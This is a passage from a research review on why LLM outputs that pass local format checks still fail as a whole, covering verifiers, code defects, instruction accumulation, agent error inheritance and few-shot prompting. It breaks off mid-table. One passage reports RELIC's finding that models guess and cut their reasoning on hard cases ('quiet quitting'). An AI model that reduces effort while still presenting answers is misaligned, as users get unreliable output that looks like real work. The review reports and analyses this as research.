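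To measure the third surface, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which outputs Rust and ensures that every verified component passes the reference test. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. A weak specification could cause these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

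The remaining 1,316 programs from the second benchmark went through further checks. One of these ran the postcondition as a program to see whether it accepted correct results and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 programs passed every check, about 35% of all the fully verified programs. The other 781 had all passed the hidden tests, so in many cases the code was probably better than its specification.

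### Defects that ordinary tests miss

Software tests can also let through code whose parts don't fit together. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to make changes to ten open-source projects. They built detectors for eight kinds of structural defect and compared the results with type checkers, test runs, security scanners and simple text searches. The 336 generations contained 67 defects:

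| Kind of defect | Found | Caught by ordinary checks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing return value, file or data field | 29 | 2 |
| Mismatch between files | 18 | 0 |
| Setting that the project never declares | 12 | 0 |
| Missing or undeclared package | 3 | 0 |
| Call that doesn't match an internal function | 3 | 0 |
| Name that refers to nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Unreachable or contradictory code | 0 | – |
| Missing access check on a web address | 0 | – |

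Type checkers caught two defects and the other methods caught none, so 65 of the 67 escaped. Most of these are global-consistency errors. For example, one file may use the field name "username" while another uses "user_name". Both names are legal, but the program fails when one file reads data from the other. A verifier whose last stage was tests would pass the output.

Defects were also much more common in the hardest tasks. Single-file changes had about 16 per 100 generations, multi-file changes had 13, and changes that cut across settings, security and data formats had 45. A verifier that relied on ordinary tests would therefore underestimate how fast global-consistency errors increase with difficulty.

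The 97% escape rate is partly a result of the study's design, because Mothukuri and Parizi built most of their detectors for problems that existing tools don't cover. The count also excludes ordinary bugs that tests caught. They confirmed all 20 defects in the four smaller categories by hand, but for the 47 defects in the two largest categories, they refined the detectors until the false alarms they had noticed disappeared. They list an independent audit as future work.

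The detectors also have a known weakness in Python, where they assume that a package has the same name in code as in the public registry. Programs import PyYAML as "yaml", for example, so the detectors could report a missing package when nothing is wrong. This matters more for the 43 real AI-generated projects that the researchers also scanned, where package problems made up 474 of 1,152 findings.

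### How to test a check

The simplest safeguard is to inspect a random sample from every category by hand, at each level of difficulty. The sample should include passes, because checking only failures can't reveal outputs that were wrongly passed. If none of 60 sampled outputs has the wrong label, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the labels in that category are wrong.

Even a few false passes can matter when most outputs pass. Suppose a verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 timetables and finds global-consistency errors in 100. If 3 of 60 sampled passes have a double booking, the best estimate is that 30 of the accepted timetables do, which would raise the total with global-consistency errors from 100 to 130. But the sample is small, so the number of accepted timetables with a double booking could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to about 80.

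Researchers should also report the score of an output that does nothing, as Dubray did, and test the checker on outputs whose quality they already know. Dubray tried the TLA+ replay on three specifications. A correct one passed all 28 steps, and one whose release did nothing failed exactly the 11 release steps. The third was too permissive, allowing the lock to go to any thread. It passed all 28 steps when the checker tested only whether the right result was possible, but only 11 when the checker required it to be the only possible result.

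Finally, a test of the whole system should use evidence that the model didn't write. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, had GLM-5.2 process 60 cases based on consumer complaints in three stages, with either clean or damaged evidence. In all nine comparisons, damaged evidence lowered the success rate while the share of outputs that parsed rose, although three of the increases could be due to chance. Anyone monitoring only the parser would have thought the system was improving. But an output counted as successful only if it parsed and had a positive value in a field for the model's own judgment of validity, so the lower success rate could mean that the model made worse decisions or that it was appropriately less confident in them.

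Outside evidence can still be incomplete. Dubray's 28 recorded steps cover only eight of the 18 possible combinations of state and action, and none shows a thread waiting for a busy lock, the behavior a spinlock is named for. On Etcd Raft, exploration found an error that the recorded steps could not reveal, so replay works best alongside the other checks.

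## Why do failures of the whole grow faster than local ones?

In familiar formats, harder tasks mostly lead to more outputs that parse but fail as a whole. Some of this increase would happen even if the model's ability stayed the same, because larger outputs have more parts that can conflict. Researchers have also found signs that models build on their own early mistakes, go wrong sooner when a task is long, lose track of details, and guess instead of working through hard problems.

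### More parts can clash

Suppose a model makes a local error, such as an illegal hour, in 1% of the lessons it writes, and any two lessons clash with a probability of 0.2%. A timetable with n lessons has n chances of a local error but n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could clash. If all these errors are independent, the chance that the timetable passes the local check is

0.99^n.

If it gets that far, the chance that it also passes the clash check is

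0.998^(n(n − 1)/2).

A failure counts as a global-consistency error only if the timetable passes the local check and then has a clash.

| Lessons | Pairs | Fail the local check | Fail the clash check (of those that reach it) | Global-consistency errors (of all failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 28% |
| 10 | 45 | 9.6% | 8.6% | 45% |
| 20 | 190 | 18.2% | 31.6% | 59% |
| 40 | 780 | 33.1% | 79.0% | 61% |
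| 80 | 3,160 | 55.2% | 99.8% | 45% |

The error rates per lesson and per pair are the same in every row, but global-consistency errors rise from 28% of failures at five lessons to 61% at forty. On average, a timetable has 0.01n local errors and 0.001n(n − 1) clashes, so clashes outnumber local errors beyond 11 lessons. The share falls at 80 lessons only because of masking, since the local check rejects more than half of the timetables before the clash check runs.

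This calculation assumes that every lesson can clash with every other. If a school hires more staff as it adds lessons, each lesson might share a teacher, class or room with only four others, which leaves 2n pairs that could clash. The result is the same at five lessons, but at forty, global-consistency errors make up 23% of failures instead of 61%. So the number of possible errors can explain why failures of the whole grow faster than local ones only if the number of interactions grows faster than the number of parts.

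Jain and Wetter's scheduling tests are consistent with this, since two models failed much sooner once the constraints interacted. However, the tests don't isolate the effect of counting.

### Twelve instructions at once

Even when no two instructions conflict, small failure rates add up. Vasileva's prompts with one to twelve instructions are a good example because a program screened out combinations that no answer could satisfy. The table gives averages over the 15 models. The last column is a prediction that assumes independent failures and a constant success rate of 70.7% per instruction, the rate measured for a single instruction.

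| Instructions | Followed each one | Followed all of them | Predicted to follow all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The close prediction doesn't show that accumulation explains everything, because the success rate per instruction wasn't constant. It fell to 40.7% with eight instructions. If successes were independent at that rate, all eight would occur together in 0.08% of answers, but the measured figure is about 75 times as high.

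Some of that excess comes from averaging over very different models. With eight instructions, GPT-5.5 followed 80.2% of them and Kimi K2.6 only 14.7%. If we assume failures are independent within each model, the chance of following all eight instructions averages 1.5% across models. The remaining gap suggests that failures cluster in certain answers. Refusals are one likely cause, since a refusal can break many instructions at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the achievable prompts they failed.

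The good fit in the last column therefore looks like a coincidence. Models followed each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grew, which lowered the rate of complete success, but clustering raised it by about the same amount.

Vasileva concludes that failures on different instructions are nearly independent, because the correlation between failures on two instructions averaged 0.067. A correlation of 0 means failing one instruction is unrelated to failing the other, and 1 means they always fail together. More than half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The strongest correlations were between instructions that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, if the first letters of five sentences must spell a word, an answer with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail that instruction too.

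A correlation of 0.067 is weak for one pair of instructions, but eight instructions form 28 pairs. If a model follows each instruction half of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all eight in 0.4% of answers. If every pair has a correlation of 0.067, a beta-binomial distribution gives 1.5%, almost four times as much. Treating failures as independent is therefore reasonable for a single pair, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a whole answer succeeds.

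The study also compares its results with a prediction that assumes independence, and reports that models beat it by 26 percentage points on single-instruction prompts. With only one instruction, the independence assumption can't affect the prediction, so the baseline must be wrong. It probably uses success rates averaged over prompts of every length, which are too low for short prompts.

Vasileva describes the results as a "phase transition", a term physicists use for abrupt changes such as ice melting. Here it refers to the widening gap between following each instruction and following all of them. Neither rate has a sudden break. The fitted chance of following all k instructions is

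e^(−0.376k) + 0.003,

so each extra instruction multiplies it by about 0.69. GPT-5.5 first fell below a 50% chance of complete success at seven instructions, while 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

The number of instructions also can't explain why the decline was uneven. With each added instruction, success rates for requirements about the whole text, such as an exact number of words or paragraphs, lost about twice as large a share of their original value as those for requirements about particular letters and words. Models almost always wrote the required number of sentences when that was the only instruction, but across prompts of all lengths they did so only 54% of the time. Their success rate at avoiding a forbidden word fell only from 98% to 90%. To meet the sentence requirement, the model has to keep count until the end, even though no single word can break it.

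When three models each made five attempts at the same prompts, they often failed the same prompt every time, even though the wording of their answers almost always differed. Bad luck alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one complete success would have risen by as much as 51 to 54 percentage points, depending on the model, but the largest measured gains were 22 to 24 points.

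### Early mistakes carry over

Language models write in order, so later parts of an output must fit the earlier ones. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage early mistakes do in software by testing ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 tasks based on the histories of real projects. Each task develops one feature over two to ten stages. In one, the agent adds a function that starts a run, then one that waits for the run to finish, then support for files.

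Hidden tests checked the code after each stage, but the agents never saw the results and continued from their own code even if it was wrong. On average, they passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the complete feature worked at the end of only 28.5% of runs. Of the 273 runs that passed the last stage, 69 failed the tests of the complete feature.

Agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Task difficulty alone could produce a gap like this, without any inherited mistakes, because an agent that fails one stage of a hard task will probably fail others. But when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. The gap also appeared for each agent separately, so differences in ability between agents can't account for all of it.

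The researchers also had three language models read the records of each run to find the mistakes. By majority vote, the models attributed 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage. One researcher labelled 90 stages without seeing the models' verdicts and reached the same verdict on all of them. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

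Inherited mistakes can make an agent seem to get worse over time even if it doesn't. Suppose it passes the first stage 63% of the time, and each later stage 70% of the time if it passed the previous one and 23% if it failed. Its overall chance of passing is then 53% at the second stage, 48% at the third and 45% at the fourth, before levelling off at about 43%.

However, this mechanism mostly adds failures to runs that have already failed. The chance that every stage passes depends only on the 63% and the 70%, not on the 23%. Inheritance causes more failures of the whole only when an early choice passes its own check but causes trouble later. For example, putting Okafor's class in the only laboratory at nine on Monday is legal, but it may leave no possible hour for Lindqvist's. In the software tests, the resulting failure would be among the 30% of stages that failed after a pass.

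Later changes seldom broke earlier work. Of the runs in which every stage passed the tests for its new behaviour, only 7.3% failed those tests on the final code.

The results also give some evidence that length alone does little harm. Among runs that had passed every earlier stage, the success rate at each stage from the second onward was between 66.6% and 77.7%, with no downward trend. Very long instructions also had only a small effect. In runs without earlier failures, agents passed the tests of new behaviour 75.0% of the time when the instructions so far totalled 1,500 to 3,000 words, and 68.6% of the time when they totalled at least 8,000.

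But a run with no failures is more likely to involve a strong agent or an easy task, so a steady success rate among these runs could hide a decline. The results for complete features give a reason to suspect this. If agents passed the first stage 63% of the time and every later one 70% of the time, they would complete 44% of two-stage tasks and 11% of six-stage tasks. They did complete 44.4% of the two-stage tasks, but they succeeded in only two of about 130 runs (1.5%) on tasks with five or more stages, which averaged about six. Either the long tasks had harder stages from the start, or agents got worse as they went on.

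### Longer tasks go wrong sooner

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) found that the length of a maze task affected how models performed at its beginning, which wouldn't happen if they had a fixed chance of error at each step. The models had to read a list of connections between rooms, collect keys for locked doors, and write out the route to a target. The main tests used mazes of 40 by 40 rooms with two keys and varied the number of actions in the correct route.

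The chance of a completely correct route of L actions fell roughly as

e^(−L/L₀),

where L₀ depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest value, 85.7, which is what an error rate of 1.2% per action would produce. It implies a 79% chance of success on a route of 20 actions and 39% on one of 80. For the small Llama 3.2 3B, L₀ was only 1.6. The researchers take the shape of this curve as a hint that errors at different steps are partly independent.

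For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one model for which Ramezanali and colleagues show results by route length, first errors moved towards the beginning as routes got longer. A fixed error rate per step should have the opposite effect. At a rate of 1.2%, the chance that the first error comes at step five is about 1.1%, however long the route is. Longer routes add more late steps at which to fail, so the first error in failed attempts should come later on average. The researchers suggest that the expected difficulty of the whole problem affects a model's reasoning from the start.

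The early errors are consistent with the success curve if long routes have more of their risk at the start and less later on, because the total risk can still grow in proportion to length. We don't know that planning causes the early errors, since the short and long routes were different problems. A long route may have a harder beginning, such as a detour away from the target to collect a key.

Models often failed by leaving out steps. As routes got longer, most of Llama 4 Maverick's actions were still correct, but it missed more of the necessary ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to collect a key, or moved between rooms that had no connecting door. Leaving out a key is like leaving out one of class 7A's mathematics lessons, because every remaining entry can be valid while the whole fails.

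Poor planning may not be the main problem, since asking models to plan made almost no difference in one test. Vasileva had three models write a plan before answering and compared the results with prompts of the same length that didn't ask for one. Each extra instruction reduced the success rate per instruction to 95.2% of its previous level with a plan and 94.8% without. The test is limited because one of the models followed the planning instructions only 56% of the time, and the other two may have planned without being told to.

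A higher output limit mattered more than a plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher limit in the prompts without a plan than in the main experiment, and its chance of complete success fell below 50% at five instructions instead of three. Some of the decline in the main results therefore came from answers that hit the output limit.

Poor planning also can't explain the first-stage failures in the software tests, because the agents received instructions for one stage at a time and couldn't have planned for later ones.

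### Losing track, familiar patterns and guessing

A model may also fail because it can't keep an accurate record of what it has done. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 12 models work through the steps of simple abstract machines. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed amount. Context-free languages, which include properly nested brackets, need a stack, which is memory that a machine can read only from the top. Context-sensitive languages need a workspace as long as the input, and recursively enumerable languages, the highest level, may need unlimited memory.

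In one task, the machine recognises palindromes such as "abba". The model has to report how many steps the machine takes, whether it accepts the word, and how many marks of each of two kinds it leaves behind. An answer counts as correct only if all four parts are right.

The paper says that performance declines steadily up the hierarchy, but its own results are less regular:

| Model | Regular | Context-free (deterministic) | Context-free (non-deterministic) | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
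|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 41.7% | 20.7% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| o3 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 23.8% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 6.9% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

Only Qwen3 did worse at each harder level. GPT-5 did worst on deterministic context-free languages and about equally well on the three harder classes, while DeepSeek did worst on the easiest class. Each level has fewer than 30 tasks, so one more correct answer would change many of these figures by four or five percentage points.

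Dong and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.1 rate the failed answers of seven models from 1 to 5. The models scored between 3.65 and 4.38 for understanding the terms, but only 2.96 to 3.98 for using the machine's rules correctly. The researchers conclude that the models usually understood the task but made mistakes carrying it out. They describe models losing track of the machine's current state, of open levels of nesting, or of several counts that had to match, but they don't report how often each problem occurred. The judge was also one of the models in the study.

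Small tracking errors also add up, as expected when each additional part is another chance for the whole task to fail. GPT-5 got 50.9% of the individual parts right on average, but it got every part of a task right only 20.0% of the time.

Many of these slips seem to be random. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 12.5% of the tasks on a single attempt, but given 32 attempts, it solved 39.1% of them at least once. In those cases, the model could carry out the whole procedure but didn't do so reliably.

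Models may also replace the actual task with a more familiar one. Claude Sonnet's textbook-like model of ZooKeeper is one example, and Sharifloo and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in programming problems. If this is right, errors should concentrate where a task departs from its well-known version, even if the output is short. It is a weaker explanation for why longer outputs would fail more often, although they do give a model more chances to depart from the specification.

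Models may also do too little work on hard cases. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) gave eight models an invented grammar and a string of up to 50 symbols and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. It tested its OpenAI models in April and May 2025. The best of them, o3, was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the largest grammars and longest strings, every model was close to chance.

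With standard methods, the work needed for this task grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as much work. Token use by five OpenAI models peaked at about a tenth of their limit, on strings of roughly a dozen symbols or fewer, and then fell as the strings got longer.

The researchers could read the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models, and they had GPT-5 label each answer as either a rule-based attempt to derive the string or a guess based on irrelevant features, such as the string's length. Rule-based attempts were most common on short strings. As the strings got longer, the models shifted to guessing at around the same point that their token use began to fall.

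Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting" and argue that o3 and o4-mini must have done the same, since their token use followed a similar curve. That is plausible, but the two models' reasoning is hidden. A valid shortcut could also reduce token use, but then accuracy shouldn't have fallen towards chance.

Reduced effort could explain why failures of the whole grow faster than local ones. A model can write a legal lesson without looking at the rest of the timetable, but checking every pair of lessons takes 10 comparisons for five lessons and 780 for forty. If the model's reasoning doesn't grow to match, more pairs go unchecked. This is still a guess, because the grammar task asked models to judge finished strings, and they may behave differently when writing long outputs.

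### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true at once, and they can strengthen one another. In the earlier example, 31.6% of timetables with 20 lessons failed the clash check. If poor tracking or guessing doubled the chance of a clash from 0.2% to 0.4% per pair, the increase would add up over the 190 pairs in each timetable, and 53.3% would fail.

The easiest place to start is to measure the rate per pair directly. A program can count every clash in every timetable that parses, including those with local errors, and divide by the number of pairs that could have clashed. If the result stays at 0.2% from five lessons to forty, there is no need for any explanation beyond counting. If it rises, changes to the task could help find out why:

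| Change | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Keep 40 lessons, but have more of them share teachers and rooms | If counting is the cause, clashes increase while local errors and the rate per pair stay the same |
| Supply the first 20 lessons, either all correct or with one planted mistake | If mistakes carry over, the planted one leads to more errors in the other 20 |
| Ask for the same ten opening lessons in a timetable of 10 or of 40 | If length does harm from the start, the opening has more errors in the longer timetable |
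| Have a program list who and what is already taken at each hour | If models lose track, clashes become much rarer |
| Give the model more reasoning tokens and require it to check every pair | If too little effort is the cause, the longest timetables improve most |

In the test with ten opening lessons, researchers should count only clashes among those ten, since clashes involving later lessons would inflate the longer timetable's total. A bad result could mean either poor planning or reduced effort, because a model that starts to guess on a long task can go wrong even at the first lesson. Comparing reasoning tokens per lesson would help distinguish the two causes.

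Wang and colleagues already have correct reference code for every stage of their 73 software tasks. After a failed stage, they could replace the agent's code with the reference version and let the agent continue. If its success rate at the next stage returned to about 70%, the defects in the code would account for most of the gap. If it stayed near 23%, the agent was probably struggling for some other reason, such as a misunderstanding carried forward in the conversation. They could test for such a misunderstanding by starting a new conversation with the same corrected code.

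## What do examples in the prompt fix, and what do they leave?

Few-shot prompting is the easiest way to try to prevent these errors, since it needs no training or second attempt. Examples might plausibly fix an output's form (brackets, keywords, field names and the like) but not its composition (how the parts fit together). If so, adding examples should make outputs fail the parser less often, but those that reach the last check should fail it about as often as before.

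The expectation is plausible because a correct example timetable contains every bracket and field name that a new one needs, but doesn't state the rule against double booking. It only shows that no teacher is in two rooms at once. The same timetable might be equally consistent with other rules, such as one that Okafor never teaches on Fridays.

Examples also show very few of the ways parts can combine. In *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Xu and Wang (2025) had models translate questions about tables into an invented language with ten functions. Each answer used four function calls, which allowed 323 valid combinations, so the three examples in a prompt showed less than 1% of them.

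### What models take from examples

Early experiments suggested that models mainly learn the format from examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in the examples with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". This barely reduced the performance of 12 models, including GPT-3, on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still helped because they showed the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the overall format.

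*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) found that multiple-choice examples about common sense considerably improved a model's answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions, but helped much less when the arithmetic questions used another answer format. In both cases, the model did better with no examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

With newer models, part of the apparent benefit of examples came from a scoring fault. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems. Common scoring programs took the last number in a response as the answer. When the prompt had no examples, models often put the answer in a marked box, as instructed, and the programs misread it. Models given examples copied a format the programs could read.

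With the scoring corrected, the stronger models usually did as well or better without examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" did little harm in most settings. Older and smaller models such as Llama 2 7B still benefited from examples after the correction, so the worked steps apparently taught them something about the mathematics too.

These tasks have short answers and few hard structural constraints, so they don't show whether a model can learn a grammar from three examples if it learned little of that grammar in training.

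### Do examples fix the form?

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, had six models write programs in five languages, with and without an example in the prompt. The example had almost no effect in any language, which might suggest that examples don't improve form. Nogueira and colleagues later left the one-example setting out of their study of compile and runtime errors because its results had been the same as those without an example.

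However, the example was a sample input and the correct output for the same problem. For a program that adds two numbers, it might be "3 4" and "7". It contained no code, so it couldn't help Qwen2.5 14B with Rust, where 42% of the model's programs failed to compile. The prompt also described the input and output formats in words, so the example added little. The experiment therefore can't show whether a worked example would have reduced syntactic errors.

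*Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* first used ordinary few-shot prompts, and none of the resulting circuits were valid. The models gave modules the wrong names, left out ports and used keywords from a newer version of the language. An example of one circuit can't supply the name and ports of another. When the prompt stated the exact name, the ports and the rules of the required version, 20% of the circuits were valid. Automatic cleanup raised this to 60%. These early tests covered only two small models and apparently just five tasks.

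*Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models did on 248 tasks with different kinds of help. The tasks used Cangjie, a programming language released in 2024 for Huawei's HarmonyOS. One prompt included three pieces of Cangjie code, which a keyword search had picked from more than 60,000 functions and classes. Another included three passages of documentation. A third included a 2,146-token grammar reference that covered 20 topics, such as loops, strings and hash maps.

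Without help, models failed mostly because they used foreign syntax, constructs from other languages that the Cangjie compiler rejects. For example, they wrote Python's "if x > 0:", which lacks the parentheses Cangjie requires. The table gives results for tasks described in English, calculated from the published rates and failure counts. A library error is a call to a function that doesn't exist or a call with the wrong arguments.

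| Help in the prompt | Passed | Foreign syntax (of all programs) | Library errors (of all programs) | Library errors (of those without foreign syntax) | Failed the tests (of those that compiled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% | 12% | 58% | 15% |
| Documentation | 17% | 51% | 22% | 45% | 15% |
| Cangjie code | 17% | 47% | 27% | 50% | 11% |
| Grammar reference | 37% | 19% | 22% | 27% | 14% |

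Retrieved code in the prompt cut the share of programs with foreign syntax from 80% to 47%, so the examples partly fixed the syntax. The gain in tasks passed varied greatly between models. GPT-5 rose from 4.8% to 33.9% with retrieved code, while Qwen3 rose only from 2.8% to 9.7%.

The grammar reference worked much better, probably because it covered more of the language. In one task, the search returned valid but irrelevant code, and the model wrote a "while" loop without parentheses. The reference explained loops in every prompt. The retrieved code also lacked the problem descriptions that normally accompany few-shot examples. The result is therefore good evidence that coverage matters, but weaker evidence that rules work better than examples.

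Among programs without foreign syntax, the share with library errors fell from 58% to 27% with the grammar reference. Across all programs, the share rose from 12% to 22%, but only because foreign syntax masked fewer library errors. These rates are approximate because language models assigned each failed program a single label based on its error messages.

Between 11% and 15% of the programs that compiled failed the tests, whatever help the models had. We would expect this if the help mainly fixed errors of form. However, fewer than 90 programs compiled when the models had no help, and the programs that compiled came from different tasks in each case.

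### When habits override examples

Giving a model a correct solution in a familiar language can make its code in another language less likely to compile. For the function tasks, Cheng, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a working Python solution as well as the Cangjie grammar reference. The share of its programs that compiled fell from 67.1% to 45.1%, and the share that passed fell from 64.0% to 44.5%. In both cases, nearly all the programs that compiled also passed. The Python solution seems to have made the model's syntax more like Python's without harming its understanding of the problem.

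Xu and Wang found that misleading names have a similar effect. In their main test, the ten functions had neutral names such as "f0". They then gave each function a misleading name, such as "bottom_k" for one that selects the highest values. The share of questions translated correctly fell from 81.4% to 52.9% for GPT-4o and from 76.8% to 13.9% for Mistral Large, although the examples used the new names consistently.

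Most of the additional errors came from models using the name that matched a function's meaning instead of the name in the examples. When the prompt also showed each function by itself, GPT-4o recovered to 87.0% and Mistral Large to 68.1%. Examples can teach new vocabulary, but they have to be clearer when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

### Zero passes in TLA+

A result from *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the whole claim about form and composition. In the study, 25 open-weight models each had to write 26 specifications from English descriptions. One prompt contained three examples, each pairing a description with a complete specification. A "progressive" prompt also had three examples, but added guidance on the parts of a specification, such as its variables and operators.

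| Prompt | Parsed | Passed the TLC model checker |
|---|---|---|
| Three examples | 173 of 650 (26.6%) | 0 of 650 |
| Three examples and guidance | 162 of 650 (24.9%) | 56 of 650 (8.6%) |

According to a note in the paper, the zero came from directory conflicts and missing modules, which are problems with the test set-up. It therefore doesn't show that the examples taught syntax and the guidance taught meaning. With examples alone, TLC failed 159 times because it couldn't find a file that the specification depended on, almost as many times as there were specifications that parsed. The researchers counted only 18 failures as genuine, and these involved invalid settings for the model checker. With the guided prompt, missing files caused only 12 failures.

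The published counts of 159 and 18 failures add up to 177, four more than the number of specifications that parsed. Even so, TLC clearly never tested most of the specifications from the plain few-shot prompt, so the zero isn't evidence that they had the wrong meaning.

The results for individual models also suggest a fault in the set-up, because a little guidance on structure seems unlikely to have made as much difference as it did for DeepSeek-R1 8B. With examples alone, 22 of that model's specifications parsed and none passed. When guidance was added, 15 parsed and 14 passed.

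Models can produce specifications that pass when the prompt gives examples but no guidance. In a separate test with this plain few-shot prompt, all 26 of GPT-5's specifications parsed and seven passed. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5, together produced 114 specifications that parsed, and 15 of those passed.

A pass is also weak evidence of correctness here. The researchers counted a specification as semantically correct if TLC accepted it, so some of the passes may be vacuous. An 8-billion-parameter model passed twice as often as GPT-5, which is suspicious even though the prompts differed.

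The study also can't show how much the examples helped with syntax, because every prompt that asked for a whole specification included them. The two prompts without examples supplied parts of the correct specification instead. Even with three complete specifications in the prompt, nearly three-quarters of the open models' attempts still didn't parse. Semicolons, which TLA+ doesn't use, appeared in 7.5% of the files.

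### Do examples leave composition unsolved?

Xu and Wang tested composition more directly by changing which combinations of functions the examples showed. In one setting, at least one example connected its functions in the same pattern as the test question, and in another, none did. The table's last column is for prompts that didn't show the pattern but included a simple example of each function the answer needed.

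| Model | Pattern shown | Pattern not shown | Pattern not shown, each function shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 79.3% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.4% | 89.8% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-2.5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| Mistral Large | 83.3% | 76.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.6% | 71.8% | 87.6% |

Accuracy was 5 to 13 percentage points lower when the examples didn't show the right pattern. This supports the idea that models don't fully generalise from one combination to another.

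Every model did better when the prompt showed each function alone than when it showed the right pattern without those simple examples. With examples of what each function did, the models could usually combine the functions in new ways. In the main test, 41 of GPT-4o's 60 errors had the right inputs but the wrong function name, so function names were evidently a bigger problem than composition. The simple examples also made the prompt longer, though, and some of the improvement could have come from having more examples.

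These answers had only four function calls. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) tests larger combinations, but its best-known result isn't about examples in the prompt. In this benchmark, models translate English questions into SPARQL, a query language, to search DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. One question combines two simpler ones by asking who is both the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama.

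The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. On the easy level, the simpler questions available for training contain up to 75% of the links in the full pattern. On the medium and hard levels, they contain up to 50% and 25%, apart from a minimum of two links. The F1 score is 1 if a query returns exactly the right results and 0 if it returns none of them.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
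| Fine-tuning on the simpler questions | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Few-shot prompting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Few-shot prompting with every necessary part in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The fall from 0.45 to 0.09 comes from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary few-shot prompting scored so low on easy questions that its score could hardly drop further on harder ones.

Missing vocabulary probably explains much of this. A query works only if it uses DBpedia's own names for relations, and a few examples on other topics won't contain the right ones. When up to ten examples in the prompt covered every part of the question, the best scores rose to about 0.5 on all three levels.

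Putting every part in the prompt still wasn't enough for large questions. On the hard level, the best few-shot method given all the parts scored an F1 of 0.89 on the smaller questions that Schmidt and colleagues had used to tune the prompt, but only 0.51 on the larger test questions. Tuning could explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it. F1 doesn't distinguish a query that fails to parse from one that returns the wrong results, so we can't tell at which stage the larger queries failed.

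The Cangjie results show a similar contrast between small and large outputs. Some tasks asked for a single function and others for a class, which contains several functions that share data. Including the grammar reference in the prompt helped far more classes compile, but about 40% of the classes that compiled with it still failed their tests, compared with about 9% of the functions.

Examples aimed at a particular kind of composition may not fix it either. A later version of the Verilog pipeline added pairs of broken and corrected state machines to the prompt. A state machine is a circuit that switches between a fixed set of conditions, such as a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. The prompt also included a table of the required transitions. The models still made the same mistakes, such as designing a turnstile that stays unlocked after someone pushes through it.

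Across all 50 tasks, the share of circuits that passed simulation rose only from 48.7% to 51.8%. Just eight of the tasks were state machines, so this average could hide a larger improvement on them. Several other things changed at the same time, so the effect of the examples can't be isolated. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Which examples to include

The most useful examples supply information that the model doesn't already know and the rest of the prompt doesn't state. If a school needs timetables in an obscure file format, several short examples that each show a different construct are probably better than three complete timetables that all use the same constructs. A short reference for the format's grammar may be better still. The prompt should list this term's teachers and rooms separately, since example timetables from earlier terms may have the wrong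 names.

Most models already write JSON well, so examples help less with it. They may still help if the school's software requires an unusual field name. None of these studies measured whether clash-free examples make clashes less common, so that remains uncertain.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would change the examples, keep the difficulty fixed and report a conditional failure rate at every check. Models could write the same set of 20-lesson timetables in an unfamiliar format, always with the rules stated in words. Only the additional material in the prompt would change:

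| Additional material | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text of the same length | The effect of a longer prompt |
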